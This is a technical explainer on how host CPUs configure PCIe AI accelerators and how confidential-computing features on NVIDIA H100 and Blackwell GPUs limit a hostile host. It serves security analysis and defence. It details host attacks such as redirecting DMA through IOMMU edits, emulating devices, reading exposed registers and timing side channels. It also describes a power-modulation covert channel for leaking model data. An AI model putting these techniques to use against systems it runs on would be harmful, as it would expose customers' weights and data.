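# Host control of PCIe and early memory setup, and the limits it sets on isolating AI accelerators

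## How a host CPU brings an accelerator into service, and what that lets it do

An AI accelerator is a chip for the large matrix calculations that neural networks depend on. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), but some vendors sell neural processing units (NPUs) or similar chips under other names. In a server, the accelerator usually sits on a card or module. It connects to the server's main processor through PCI Express (PCIe), the standard link for such devices. The host is that processor together with its firmware, its operating system and, in a cloud, the hypervisor that divides the machine into virtual machines. The host loads the model, supplies the inputs, starts the work and collects the results.

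The host also sets up the accelerator. *How Flexible is CXL's Memory Protection?*, by Stark, Markettos and Moore, describes PCIe and its ancestors as interconnects that let a host configure peripheral devices, manipulate them and map their memory into a shared address space. The host has this control over a data-centre GPU just as it does over a sound card.

This is mostly harmless while one organisation owns both the server and the data. It matters when a company puts valuable model weights or private conversations on rented accelerators, because somebody else then controls the host. A hostile host can threaten four properties, and a defence can secure one without securing another. The host breaks confidentiality if it reads the weights, inputs or results, integrity if it alters them or the computation without anyone noticing, and availability if it stops the work or deprives it of resources.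 The fourth property is the secrecy of activity patterns. A host that can do none of these things may still learn when the accelerator is busy, how much data it moves and what sort of job it is probably running.

### From power-on to a working accelerator

At power-on, the server has no usable main memory. Firmware first trains the memory controller by finding the timings and voltages at which the memory chips respond reliably. It then lays out the physical address map, which assigns some addresses to memory and others to devices. The root complex is the hardware, normally inside the CPU, that connects the processor and memory to the PCIe devices. When the processor reads or writes a device address, the root complex turns the access into a packet and sends it down a PCIe link. This method is called memory-mapped input/output (MMIO), and it lets software control a device with ordinary loads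 and stores to the device's addresses.

Next, host software has to find out what is plugged in. Every PCIe function (a device can have up to eight) has a block of registers called its configuration space, which software selects by bus, device and function number. OSDev Wiki's *PCI*, a reference for people who write their own operating systems, explains that software checks a position by reading its vendor ID. If the result is 0xFFFF, a value that no vendor holds, nothing is there. The simplest scan tries 32 device positions on each of 256 buses, or 8,192 positions in all. A better one starts at bus 0 and follows the bridges, the components that connect one bus to another. (To software, a PCIe switch is a set of bridges.) As it goes, the host writes into each bridge the number of the bus directly below it and the highest bus number anywhere below it. This whole process of discovery and assignment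 is called enumeration.

The accelerator receives its own bus number in the same pass. Under a draft of the PCIe 4.0 specification, a function must capture the bus and device numbers that arrive with each configuration write it completes, and must put them in the requester ID of every request it later sends. Naik (2017) quoted this rule in *Doubt on first access for PCIe device*, a query to the Linux kernel mailing lists, and asked how a device could answer the first read, before it had any number. The kernel developer Lorenzo Pieralisi replied that the answer travels back using the requester's ID, so the device doesn't need its own yet; until the first write it fills in zeros. O'Reilly's *Memorize Your Identity*, an extract from a PCIe textbook, explains that the function number is built into the device and the bridge above it supplies the bus and device numbers.

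Another developer in the thread, Jon Masters, added that the firmware assigns these numbers at boot and the operating system may renumber them later. A network card leaves the factory with its own address, but an accelerator has no equivalent on the PCIe bus, and a remote customer cannot tell from a bus number which chip is behind it.

Memory addresses come from the host as well. A general PCI function has up to six base address registers (BARs), each of which holds the host address at which one region of the device's registers or memory appears. The designer of the device fixes the size of the region, and the host picks the place. Oracle's *Writing Device Drivers* gives the job to system firmware, which has to discover the size before it can assign anything. The trick for doing so is old and rather neat. For a 16 MB region and a 32-bit BAR it goes like this:

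1. Host software switches off the device's response to ordinary accesses, because some devices mistake the next step for a real one, and saves the BAR's current value.
2. It writes 0xFFFFFFFF, all ones, to the BAR.
3. It reads the BAR back and gets 0xFF000000. The lowest 24 bits have stayed at zero because the circuitry does not let anyone set them. (The bottom four bits of a memory BAR describe its type, so software masks them out in any case.)
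4. It inverts the result, which gives 0x00FFFFFF, and adds one. The region is 0x01000000 bytes long: 16,777,216 bytes, or 16 MB.
5. It writes the address it has chosen, say 0xE1000000. Once the device's memory response is back on, the region occupies 0xE1000000 to 0xE1FFFFFF.

Only the top eight bits accept a value, so the host can choose from 256 positions in a 32-bit address space, all on 16 MB boundaries. Larger regions may need 64-bit addresses. Efinix's *Base Address Register 0 @0x10*, a page from a PCIe controller manual, explains that two neighbouring BARs act as one for these addresses. In every case, the host supplies the address for a region whose size the device supplies. Region sizes are powers of two, so an accelerator with 80 GB of memory would need a 128 GB region to expose all of it at once.

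If the accelerator sits behind bridges, it needs both a correct BAR and bridges that forward its addresses. Each bridge has base and limit registers that define windows, the ranges of addresses it passes downstream, with separate windows for I/O, ordinary memory and prefetchable memory (memory that software can read without side effects). If the accelerator is behind two bridges, both must have a window that covers 0xE1000000 to 0xE1FFFFFF, and the outer bridge's windows must also cover everything else beneath it. If either bridge's window does not cover the accelerator's range, the accelerator is present and has a valid BAR, but memory accesses to that range do not reach it.

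The host then enables the device by setting two bits in its command register. The Memory Space bit lets the device respond to accesses within the address ranges its BARs define. The Bus Master bit lets it start its own accesses, which allows direct memory access (DMA), in which a device reads or writes system memory without the processor copying the data. Accelerators depend on DMA because model weights can run to tens or hundreds of gigabytes. But if nothing restricts its DMA, a device could read any page of the machine's memory.

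The IOMMU supervises devices' memory accesses by translating and checking the addresses they use. Suppose the accelerator sends a read for address 0x5000. The IOMMU takes the requester ID from the packet, finds the translation table for that ID, and looks up the entry for the address, which might map it to physical page 0x81234000 with read permission. If there is no entry, the access fails. A careful operating system fills in the tables before it sets the Bus Master bit. The check depends on the host, which assigns the requester ID and writes the table.

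The host completes the setup by configuring interrupts, the signals a device sends when it has finished a job or hit an error. A modern PCIe device raises an interrupt by writing a small value to a particular address, and the operating system or driver supplies both.

### The powers that follow

Ordinary PCIe does not make these settings permanent. Host software can rewrite a BAR, a bridge window or an IOMMU table during a job as easily as at boot, unless another mechanism prevents it.

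**Reading and writing exposed regions.** Through MMIO the host can reach whatever the vendor has placed behind the BARs, which on an ordinary GPU includes the registers that run the chip. *SoK* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, NDSS security conference, February 2026), a survey of 51 designs for protecting accelerators, lists what a compromised operating system or hypervisor can do with that access: change the register that points to the accelerator's page tables, start or end a task early, and order unauthorised data transfers. This access threatens both confidentiality and integrity. According to the survey, directly accessing a victim's data is harder on accelerators with their own memory than on chips that share memory with the CPU, but that gives little protection if the host can command the accelerator to copy the data out.

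**Redirecting or dropping traffic.** The host can move a BAR, close a bridge window, or change the address that interrupts go to. Redirection is easier with a virtual machine, which normally sees only the configuration space that the hypervisor presents to it. Wang and colleagues describe a host that routes the victim's tasks to an unexpected or emulated device and watches the computation there. An emulated GPU could receive the model weights in plaintext and then pass the work to a real GPU. Dropping traffic is simpler, and a single write is enough to end a training run. According to OSDev Wiki, writing zero to the command register disconnects a device from everything except configuration accesses, and this is the only function of the register that every device must support.

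Host software can remap an accelerator's memory accesses by editing the IOMMU tables. It can make the accelerator read a stale page or write its results where another program can see them. It can also give another device it controls access to the same buffers. Engineers built the IOMMU to protect the host from its devices, but that protection can fail. Stark and colleagues cite demonstrated attacks in which malicious hardware on a Thunderbolt port, which carries PCIe, reached sensitive memory with the IOMMU enabled. For someone renting an accelerator, the bigger problem is that the tables are controlled by the host, which they may not trust.

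Software can reset the accelerator or cut its power in several ways. A function-level reset, on devices that support it, resets a single function. Setting a bit in the control register of the bridge above the device resets everything below that bridge. The motherboard can assert the reset signal to the slot, and the server's management controller can usually turn off the power. Afterwards, the BARs and command bits return to their defaults, so the host has to configure the accelerator again.

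Resetting an accelerator interrupts its availability, and can also expose confidential data if the reset removes the accelerator's protections but leaves its data in memory. Wang and Oswald (2024), in *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems*, observe that GPUs have historically lacked the safeguards CPUs have against reading data left in memory. A sound design wipes the memory before allowing access again.

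**Watching.** The host submits or at least carries the work, so it can time every command and count every byte. Suppose a hypervisor records 60 GB going to an accelerator once, followed by a few kilobytes in and out every few seconds for a week. Without reading any plaintext, the hypervisor's operator could reasonably guess that someone has loaded a language model of about 30 billion parameters, at two bytes each, and is serving users with it. Wang and Oswald note that physical signals (power consumption, electromagnetic emissions and timing) also reveal what a chip is doing, and that GPUs tend to emit more of them than CPUs do. Most accelerators also send the host telemetry on their utilisation, temperature and power.

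### Trusting the chip without the software

Wang and Oswald define a system's trusted computing base as all the hardware, firmware and software that the system counts as trusted in providing its secure environment. A flaw in any part of it puts the system's whole claim to be secure in doubt. The customer's problem is that, on an ordinary server, the trusted computing base for an accelerator job includes the entire host, with its firmware, hypervisor, drivers and administrators. The obvious remedy is to remove some of these from the trusted computing base.

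Most designs trust the host CPU's hardware but distrust the host software that configures it, because the software is easier to change. The root complex and the IOMMU are circuits in the CPU, while the bridge windows, translation tables and BAR values are data that software writes. A cloud administrator can replace that software in an afternoon, whereas changing the circuits takes the manufacturer or a well-equipped laboratory. This division only helps if the hardware rejects some of the software's instructions, and CPU makers have added features that make it do so.

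Those features create a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-protected area meant to keep out even privileged software. In data centres, the common form is the confidential VM, a virtual machine whose memory the CPU encrypts and protects from the hypervisor. Intel's version is TDX, AMD's is SEV-SNP and Arm's is CCA. *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization* (Reshetova and Bilbao) sets out the threat model that Linux developers use for these machines. The hypervisor still creates and destroys the virtual machine and manages its resources, but a trusted intermediary, in hardware or a small piece of software, limits what the hypervisor can access.

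Their list of what remains exposed overlaps heavily with the setup described above. It includes MMIO, DMA, PCI configuration space, shared memory pages, interrupts and side channels. A misbehaving host keeps full control of data moving between the virtual machine and any device the host manages, so it can read, alter or replay that data. It can also send malformed values through the same interfaces to try to exploit a driver bug. Such a bug could give the host control of the kernel inside the confidential VM, along with any keys the VM uses to talk to its accelerator.

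Reshetova and Bilbao exclude denial of service from their threat model because the host controls processor time, memory and network bandwidth and can withhold them at any time. However, LWN, a news site for Linux developers, reports Reshetova's warning that some crashes, such as those involving memory corruption, can be the starting point for an attack that leaks or corrupts data. A threat model that excludes denial of service therefore can't assume that every crash is harmless.

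Of the 51 designs that Wang and colleagues surveyed, 42 rely on a CPU TEE. Wang and Oswald write that TEEs are fast and fairly easy to deploy compared with purely cryptographic methods, but that their security depends on trust in the manufacturer and is hard to prove rigorously. The main CPU does not have to be in charge. On Amazon's Nitro servers, as Stark and colleagues describe them, a separate PCIe card is the root of trust and configures the motherboard, including the CPU and memory, before any customer's work runs. This gives the CPU and its software much less control, but the customer has to trust Amazon's card.

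### Proving what is in the slot

A confidential VM needs a way to tell a real accelerator from an imitation. The vendor ID, the bus number and the contents of the BARs all reach it through the host, so none of them proves the device is genuine. That proof comes from attestation, a signed report of the device's identity, firmware and settings that a remote party can check. Typically, the manufacturer gives each chip a private key that never leaves it. As the chip starts, its hardware computes a cryptographic hash of the firmware it loads. Later, the verifier sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs the hash, its settings and that number together. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hash with the published value for good firmware. The host can delay or discard the report, but it cannot forge one without the key, and the random number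 prevents it from reusing an old one.

Attestation is the hardware counterpart of zero trust, a broader idea from network security. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), issued by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as SP 800-207, defines zero trust as a set of concepts for making accurate, least-privilege decisions on each access request "in the face of a network viewed as compromised". Rose and colleagues compare the older approach to an airport, where everyone who has passed the security checkpoint is trusted and can move around the boarding area. According to NIST's summary, physical location confers no trust, and neither does logical or network location.

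"Zero Trust Architecture" (Rose et al.) covers enterprise networks, so applying it inside a server is an analogy, though a close one. Components on a conventional PCIe bus trust each other because of their positions. The accelerator obeys the host because the host is upstream, and the host's software trusts the accelerator because it answered at the right bus number. Under zero trust, each component would have to prove its identity and state, and would get only the access its task requires. For remote users, the paper assumes that someone is monitoring all traffic on the local network and may be modifying it, which also describes a hostile host fairly well.

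The analogy is weaker for telemetry. Their seventh tenet is that an enterprise should collect as much information as possible about the state of its equipment and communications. But a customer who wants to hide activity patterns from the host may ask for telemetry throttling, which means disabling, coarsening or slowing the measurements an accelerator reports. A dishonest operator can use these measurements to profile the job, though an honest one can also use them to spot faults.

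### What control of enumeration does and does not give the host

The host assigns every address and routes every packet, but encryption can keep it from reading the data an accelerator processes. Suppose a confidential VM has checked an accelerator's attestation report and agreed with it on an encryption key that the host does not have. Devices cannot access the VM's private memory, so the VM encrypts its data and puts it in a bounce buffer, which is unprotected shared memory. The accelerator fetches the data by DMA and decrypts it on the chip. The host can still move BARs, edit IOMMU tables and redirect packets, but it can obtain only ciphertext. If it changes a byte, the message fails its authentication check, and if it replays an old message, the message counter exposes the replay. Linux guests already protect their disks in a similar way, and LWN describes confidential VMs encrypting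 their own storage while the host continues to handle it.

| Property | Host powers that threaten it on an unprotected accelerator | What is left once the VM and the accelerator encrypt and authenticate their traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Reading exposed memory; routing data to an emulated device; pointing DMA at pages the host can read | Reads through a BAR, if the accelerator still answers them |
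| Integrity | Writing registers, page tables and commands; swapping or replaying buffers | Writes to any register or command path that the encryption does not cover |
| Availability | Dropping traffic, clearing the command register, resetting, cutting power | All of it |
| Secrecy of activity patterns | Counting and timing transfers, commands and interrupts; reading telemetry | Nearly all of it |

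These protections mainly improve confidentiality and integrity. They do little to hide activity patterns, because encryption conceals a message's contents but not its size or timing. They do not improve availability, and a failed authentication check can itself halt a job. The gains in confidentiality and integrity depend on conditions that the host is well placed to attack. Protection must start before the host can tamper with anything that matters, which makes early memory setup worth attacking. The settings that the VM checked must also stay unchanged, which is why some device interfaces lock after inspection.

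The accelerator also needs host access restriction, which is hardware that blocks host reads and writes to its protected registers and memory. Without it, the host could read the decrypted weights through a BAR, and encrypting the traffic would achieve little. NVIDIA's H100 GPU has a firewall for this purpose.

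## NVIDIA H100: blocking the host from registers and memory

The H100 is a data-centre GPU from NVIDIA's Hopper generation, and NVIDIA describes it as the first GPU to support confidential computing. To do this, it needs a confidential VM on an AMD or Intel server. The customer's software runs in that VM, and the hypervisor assigns the whole GPU to the VM. NVIDIA's design has to keep the host out of the GPU's registers and memory. It also has to move data between the VM and the GPU over a PCIe link whose traffic the host may be recording or altering.

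NVIDIA has published overviews of this design but few details, and most of the firmware is closed. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), from IBM Research and Ohio State University, reconstructed much of the missing detail in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. They added logging to NVIDIA's open-source drivers, intercepted calls from the closed ones, and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents. Parts of their account are still inference, because they could not watch the firmware run inside the chip.

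### How confidential mode starts

NVIDIA's own outline comes from Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, a white paper that divides a confidential session into eight steps. With the details that Gu and colleagues add, the sequence on an H100 is roughly this:

1. An administrator on the host switches the GPU's mode setting to confidential. The setting sits in a small non-volatile memory chip attached to the GPU.
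2. The host resets the GPU, because a new setting takes effect only after a reset. The reset also clears whatever the previous user left in registers and memory.
3. The GPU starts its firmware in a chain, checking NVIDIA's signature on each piece before running it. The chain inside the GPU begins with a small controller called the Foundation Security Processor.
4. The firmware marks out the protected part of the GPU's memory and turns on the firewall.
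5. The confidential VM boots and loads NVIDIA's driver. The driver sends more signed firmware, this time for the GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the chip's resources. The Foundation Security Processor verifies the signature, and the driver and the GSP agree on encryption keys.
6. The VM asks for an attestation report and checks it.
7. If the report passes, the VM marks the GPU as ready and the driver starts accepting work.
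8. When the customer has finished, the GPU destroys the session keys and wipes its memory, and the hypervisor can give it to somebody else.

It is unclear which processor carries out step 4. NVIDIA named the Foundation Security Processor in a conference talk, but a different security controller, SEC2, in its patents. Gu and colleagues think this makes no difference to security, because both controllers are inside the trusted boundary.

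The untrusted host performs the first two steps, but the VM checks the result in step 6, so the customer doesn't have to trust the host. As far as Gu and colleagues can tell, only SEC2 can read the chip's built-in identity key, and SEC2 signs the attestation report with a second key derived from the same hierarchy of identities. The VM checks the report's signature and firmware hashes, and can also ask NVIDIA whether it has revoked the chip. The report would fail verification if the host had left confidential mode off or loaded an old, vulnerable firmware version.

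The key agreement in step 5 uses the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard that hardware components use to authenticate each other and set up an encrypted session. SPDM relies on a Diffie–Hellman exchange. In the textbook version, both sides know a large prime *p* and a number *g*, which are public. The driver picks a secret number *a* and sends *g*^*a* mod *p*. The GPU picks a secret number *b* and sends *g*^*b* mod *p*. Each side raises what it received to the power of its own secret, and both get *g*^(*ab*) mod *p*. The host carries both messages and can copy them, but it cannot practically compute the shared value if the numbers are large enough.

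A host could try to decrypt all traffic between the driver and the GPU by running a separate key exchange with each. To prevent this, the driver uses the chip's certified identity to verify that it is exchanging keys with a genuine GPU.

The driver and the GPU derive all their working keys from this one shared secret. Gu and colleagues list six keys for traffic with the GSP, six for SEC2, and 32 for the eight logical copy engines, which move bulk data in and out of the chip. Each copy engine has separate keys for each direction, and for ordinary programs and the operating system kernel. The VM's copies of all 44 keys are in its private memory, so an attacker who breaks into the VM gets them without attacking the GPU. Gu and colleagues therefore treat a compromise of the VM as a compromise of the GPU's protection too.

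### The register filter and the protected region

On the H100, BAR0 is a 16 MB region that holds the control registers, and BAR2 is a window into the GPU's memory. Confidential mode restricts each with a separate mechanism, and NVIDIA calls the two mechanisms together a PCIe firewall.

The H100 restricts the host's access to registers with the BAR0 decoupler. The host still has to manage the card, so the decoupler leaves a limited set of registers open for that purpose and hides the others, mostly by returning zero when the host reads them.

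NVIDIA sets aside most of the GPU's memory as a Compute Protected Region. The firewall blocks the host from accessing this region through BAR2. Other devices can reach the small part of memory outside the region.

Besides blocking the host's reads, the H100 must restrict the GPU's own engines, which could otherwise move data out of the protected region. For example, a faulty program on the GPU could copy model weights to unprotected memory, where the host could read them without breaching the firewall. To prevent this, the hardware raises a fault if a compute engine tries to access memory outside the protected region after it has accessed memory inside. The copy engines may move data across the boundary, but they encrypt data leaving the region, and they decrypt data entering it and check that it hasn't been altered.

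The H100 controls access to the region but keeps everything inside it in plaintext, whereas a confidential VM's memory in the server is both access-controlled and encrypted. This choice is defensible because the GPU's high-bandwidth memory sits in the same package as the processor, which makes the wires between them harder to probe than those of ordinary memory modules. Gu and colleagues note that opening the package would probably destroy the chip, and the threat model excludes the attempt. Leaving the memory unencrypted also lets the compute engines use it at full speed.

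Because data in the H100's protected memory region is not encrypted, its confidentiality against host software depends on the access checks alone. If a bug in the firewall opened a path to that region, the host could read weights and prompts in plaintext.

### Reading every address in BAR0

Gu and colleagues tested the BAR0 decoupler by acting as a hostile host. Their program read every four-byte field in BAR0 in order, which takes 4,194,304 reads for a 16 MB region. They ran the scan with confidential mode off and on, and sorted the results into zeros, error codes (which begin with the hexadecimal digits "bad") and other values.

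| Answer | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on |
|---|---|---|
| Non-zero value | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 fields) |
| Zero | about 11.8% | 99.78% |
| Error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

The earlier version of the paper describes two H100s, one in each mode. The MLSys 2026 conference version describes a single H100 scanned in both modes, which makes the comparison cleaner. The percentages and the count of 1,042 are the same in both versions. The team reported its findings to NVIDIA's product security group, but the newer version mentions no reply.

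The scan is good evidence that the decoupler exists and covers nearly all of the register space. With the mode off, roughly 333,000 fields returned a value, about 320 times as many as with it on. When the mode is on, a host can't copy out the chip's register state by reading BAR0 from end to end.

It is much weaker evidence of how dangerous the remaining fields are. NVIDIA does not document what its registers do, so the 1,042 could all be harmless fields such as temperature readings and version numbers, or they could include one register that matters a great deal. A few uses are known. The driver uses some BAR0 registers to learn when the GPU has logged a memory fault, and on newer GPUs administrators set the confidential-mode bit itself through BAR0. Most of the 1,042 remain unexplained. Gu and colleagues ask NVIDIA to publish what the exposed registers are for and why the host needs them,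 which seems reasonable because customers are supposed to verify the product.

The number is also uncertain in both directions. A readable register that contained zero would look the same as a hidden one, so the host may be able to read more than 1,042 fields. Some of the 1,042 may hold constants from which an attacker would learn nothing. The program also tested only reads, but a register can ignore reads and still accept writes, which matter more for integrity. These figures therefore don't show which registers a hostile host could change, or what would happen if it did.

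### One tensor's route into the GPU

With BAR2 closed, the VM needs another way to get data into the GPU. A typical weight matrix in a language model, for example, is a tensor (an array of numbers) with 4,096 by 4,096 entries at two bytes each, or about 33.6 MB.

It starts in the confidential VM's private memory, which the CPU encrypts with a key that belongs to this VM alone.

NVIDIA's software inside the VM then encrypts the tensor a second time, with the key for traffic to one particular copy engine. It uses AES-GCM with a 256-bit key and an initialisation vector, a 96-bit number that changes with every message. This produces ciphertext and a short authentication tag, which the software writes to a bounce buffer in shared memory. The whole tensor may not fit at once. On a newer B200 GPU, researchers counted decryption calls for data coming back from the chip and found an average of about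 517 KB per call. At that size, this tensor would need about 65 pieces.

Next the copy engine fetches each piece by DMA. The host can copy, corrupt or hold back a piece on the way, but it can read only ciphertext, and the tag check fails if the piece has been changed. The check also fails if the host sends piece 12 again in place of piece 13, because the GPU keeps its own count of messages instead of taking the number from the sender.

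The copy engine checks the tag, decrypts the piece and writes it to the protected region. The compute engines then read the tensor from there as plaintext. Results return by the reverse route, encrypted with the key for that direction.

| Where the tensor is | Form | What keeps the host out |
|---|---|---|
| VM's private memory | Encrypted by the CPU | A key that only the CPU hardware holds |
| Bounce buffer and PCIe link | Encrypted with AES-GCM | A session key that the VM and the GPU hold |
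| Compute Protected Region | Plaintext | The firewall; there is no key |

One part of this route is partly inferred, because CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for running programs on its GPUs, is closed-source and handles most bulk transfers without involving the drivers that outsiders can inspect. Gu and colleagues intercepted CUDA's calls to an encryption library and saw that CUDA used the copy-engine keys, which fits the account above. They describe the rest as reasoned speculation.

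Gu and colleagues found that the contents of messages entering or leaving the GPU were encrypted on the paths they could inspect. However, some queue pointers and completion signals travel in plaintext, where the host can read them and in some cases change them. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that any request or response entering or leaving the GPU must be encrypted, which does not hold for these pointers and signals.

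### Several GPUs, and the move to Blackwell

A large model does not fit on one GPU, but the first version of confidential mode allowed only one GPU per VM. GPUs in the same server exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's own fast connection, through switch chips called NVSwitches. If the model's intermediate results cross those links in plaintext, an attacker with access to the hardware could try to read them.

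On Hopper, NVIDIA addressed this with a mode called Protected PCIe, which assigns all eight GPUs and all four switches in a server to one confidential VM. Traffic between the CPU and the GPUs still goes through encrypted bounce buffers, but traffic between the GPUs is unencrypted. The customer can use the memory and speed of all eight GPUs but isn't protected against someone who taps NVLink.

Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, has encryption hardware for NVLink. Sources disagree about when customers could use it, mostly because they date from different points in the roll-out. Nertney and Mandakolathur described encrypted groups of up to eight Blackwell GPUs in August 2025. That same month, NVIDIA (2025) limited Blackwell to one GPU per VM in its release notes for driver 580, but called the limit temporary. A user later reported eight-GPU B200 systems working with driver 590 in the NVIDIA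 developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* NVIDIA now lists support for up to eight GPUs with NVLink encryption on its B200 and B300 server platforms.

Bounce buffers have stayed in use longer than NVIDIA's diagrams might suggest. The white paper presents an alternative for Blackwell, in which the GPU reads the confidential VM's memory directly over an encrypted PCIe link. This needs support from the CPU, GPU, firmware and drivers together, and Gu and colleagues found that with driver 590 both Hopper and Blackwell still used only bounce buffers. NVIDIA's notes for a driver dated 3 August 2026, *Version 595.91.07(Linux)/596.86(Windows)* (2026), still refer to confidential modes that use them. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* also lists Rubin, the newest hardware generation, as a supported platform.

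According to NVIDIA's driver 580 notes, the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card with memory chips outside the GPU's package, encrypts traffic between the GPU and those chips. The B200 entry in the same notes does not include this claim. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) states that confidential mode keeps data encrypted in GPU memory, but the study did not test any security property, and NVIDIA's documents do not support the statement for the B200. It is safer to assume that the B200, like the H100, protects its memory by controlling access rather than encrypting it.

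### What the protection costs

Asad and Grunseid measured how fast language models ran on a server with eight B200s and Intel CPUs, first with protection on and then with it off, using the same disks and GPUs. With protection on, the GPUs were in confidential mode and the virtual machine was also confidential, so the figures reflect the combined effect of both.

| Workload | Loss from protection |
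|---|---|
| One GPU, standard serving software with no tuning | 35–39% |
| One GPU, tuned and patched software | under 1% |
| Large model on four GPUs, tuned | about 1.5% |
| The same model on eight GPUs, tuned | about 3% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

Asad and Grunseid attribute the 35–39% loss to a forced wait. The standard serving software normally prepares the next step while the GPU finishes the current one. In confidential mode, it must wait at every step for the new token (a word or part of a word) to come back from the GPU, so the two steps no longer overlap. On one GPU with that overlap already switched off, the loss was only about 2%.

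Launching work on the GPU also takes longer with protection on, because each command has to pass through an encrypted channel to the GSP. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.45 microseconds per launch without protection and 15.7 with it. To test the effect on a language model, they wrote a small program that needs about 181 launches per output step. When the program sent the launches one at a time, a step took 2.6 milliseconds without protection and 6.4 with it. When they recorded the whole sequence as a CUDA graph, which the program submits as a single command, a step took 2.50 milliseconds without protection and 2.59 with it. The result of under 1% on one GPU came from using both CUDA graphs and patches to the serving software.

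Graphs do not help with traffic between GPUs. NVLink encryption adds a roughly constant delay per byte, so jobs that spend a larger share of their time exchanging data slow down more. Training slows down more than tuned inference because it exchanges a lot of data. Calculations run at almost the same speed in both modes, as one would expect if the GPU works on plaintext.

Moving data through the bounce buffer is slow too, at around 10 GB per second for each GPU. The current software encrypts each GPU's traffic on one CPU core at a time, and adding threads either has no effect or slows the transfer. At 10 GB per second, the 33.6 MB tensor takes about 3.4 milliseconds. Loading 160 GB of weights onto one GPU would take at least 16 seconds, which hardly matters for a service that then runs for weeks.

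NVIDIA claims inference at up to 98% of normal performance, and the benchmark's tuned results agree. Two people at Confidential.ai wrote the benchmark. The company presumably has a commercial interest in showing low overhead, but they report the bad configurations as prominently as the good ones. They tested one server and left out start-up, attestation and traffic between servers. That traffic could matter a good deal for the largest training runs. NVIDIA's driver 580 notes list GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card exchange data with a GPU without going through the CPU's memory, as incompatible with confidential mode.

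### What the host can still do

The host still controls the server, so it can reset the GPU, change its mode, install different firmware on it, move it from one VM to another, or cut its power. Gu and colleagues assume an attacker who can do all of this, including through the server's management controller.

NVIDIA's design keeps the host from using these powers to reach the data. If the host resets the GPU in the middle of a job, the session keys are lost and the GPU wipes its memory before anyone else can use it. If the host reassigns the GPU to a second VM, that VM gets a GPU with no data left on it and has to agree on new keys. If the host changes the firmware, the change appears in the next attestation report. The management controller can read little more than the card's general health, and confidential mode disables the debugging port and the performance counters.

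Within a session, the driver sends signed commands to SEC2 to wipe memory that a program has released. The host cannot forge these commands, but SEC2 cannot encrypt its replies, so the signal that a wipe has finished travels unprotected. Gu and colleagues point out that a host could tamper with it. This looks like a small risk to integrity rather than an easy way for the host to read anything, because the memory stays behind the firewall and belongs to the same VM.

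The H100's protections don't cover availability. Gu and colleagues exclude denial of service from the threat model, and so do Nertney and Mandakolathur, who give the examples of a hypervisor disconnecting a customer's network or a GPU's power. A host that resets the GPU during a training run learns nothing about the model, but the customer loses all the work since the last saved copy, and the host can repeat the reset.

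A service that uses NVIDIA's confidential computing may still trust the host, depending on the deployment. NVIDIA's current documentation includes a deployment in which the customer runs both the host and the workload. The trust boundary then excludes the company that owns the building but includes the customer's own host software and administrators.

Even in the stricter arrangement, much depends on the customer carrying out the check in step 6. NVIDIA provides a developer mode that keeps the encryption but turns the performance counters back on so that programmers can tune their code. The host controls the mode setting and could select developer mode. Attestation would then fail, and a VM that checks the result would stop there. But NVIDIA acknowledges in its driver 580 notes that a GPU in developer mode starts with its ready flag already set, so the driver will accept work even if nobody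 has checked the attestation report. A customer who skips attestation could run a whole job with the counters on and not notice.

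## Telemetry: what the host can still learn, and what throttling changes

Performance counters are registers that count events inside a chip, such as memory reads or instructions of a certain kind. Programmers use them to tune code, but the counts also reveal a good deal about that code. For example, a network with wide layers produces different counts from one with narrow layers. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, NVIDIA disables the counters in full confidential mode for this reason.

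Switching the counters off is the most complete form of telemetry throttling, but an accelerator can throttle only the measurements it reports itself. It can withhold its power reading, round it to the nearest 50 watts or update it once a minute. Someone can still read a meter on the server's power supply, and a hypervisor can still record when each transfer starts.

| What the host can observe | Source of the measurement | Can the accelerator throttle it? |
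|---|---|---|
| Performance counters, utilisation, clock speeds | Accelerator | Yes |
| Chip power and temperature, as sent to the driver or management controller | Accelerator | Yes |
| Times and sizes of PCIe packets | Host | No |
| Interrupts, queue pointers, use of bounce buffers | Host | No |
| Power drawn by the whole server | Power supply or external meter | No |

Where the answer is "No", the accelerator and the VM can only change their own behaviour, for example by sending dummy data, which takes more resources than hiding a telemetry reading.

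Confidential mode also limits the management controller to what Nertney and Mandakolathur call an "anonymous card health-only level of detail". They don't say which readings remain available or how often those readings change, so a customer cannot tell from the white paper how much information the readings leak.

Someone with physical access can also measure the chip's electromagnetic emissions, which no telemetry setting affects. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) measured these emissions close to a GPU and extracted neural-network parameters from its Tensor Cores, the units that perform matrix multiplication. NVIDIA excludes sophisticated physical attacks from its threat model.

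Most of what a host can observe threatens the secrecy of activity patterns, and also the confidentiality of data when the patterns depend on it. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes an attack on encrypted internet traffic between users and language models. The models produce text one token at a time, the services stream it as it appears, and the encryption preserves the sizes of the pieces. A trained classifier can use those sizes and their timing to infer whether a conversation is about a chosen sensitive topic. A host that watches small encrypted transfers leave a GPU at every step has a comparable record, although the attack's accuracy may not carry over to PCIe.

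### Accidental leaks and deliberate signals

In a side channel, the victim's code accidentally leaks a secret through its use of time, power or memory, and the attacker measures the effect. A covert channel also needs a deliberate sender. For example, malicious code hidden in a library that the customer runs on a confidential GPU could read the model's data. It couldn't send the data to the host in plaintext, because the copy engines encrypt whatever leaves the protected region. But it could multiply matrices for a second to signal a 1 and sit idle for a second to signal a 0, and the host could read the message from a power meter at one bit per second. The GPU's attestation report would look fine, because the GPU and its firmware are genuine.

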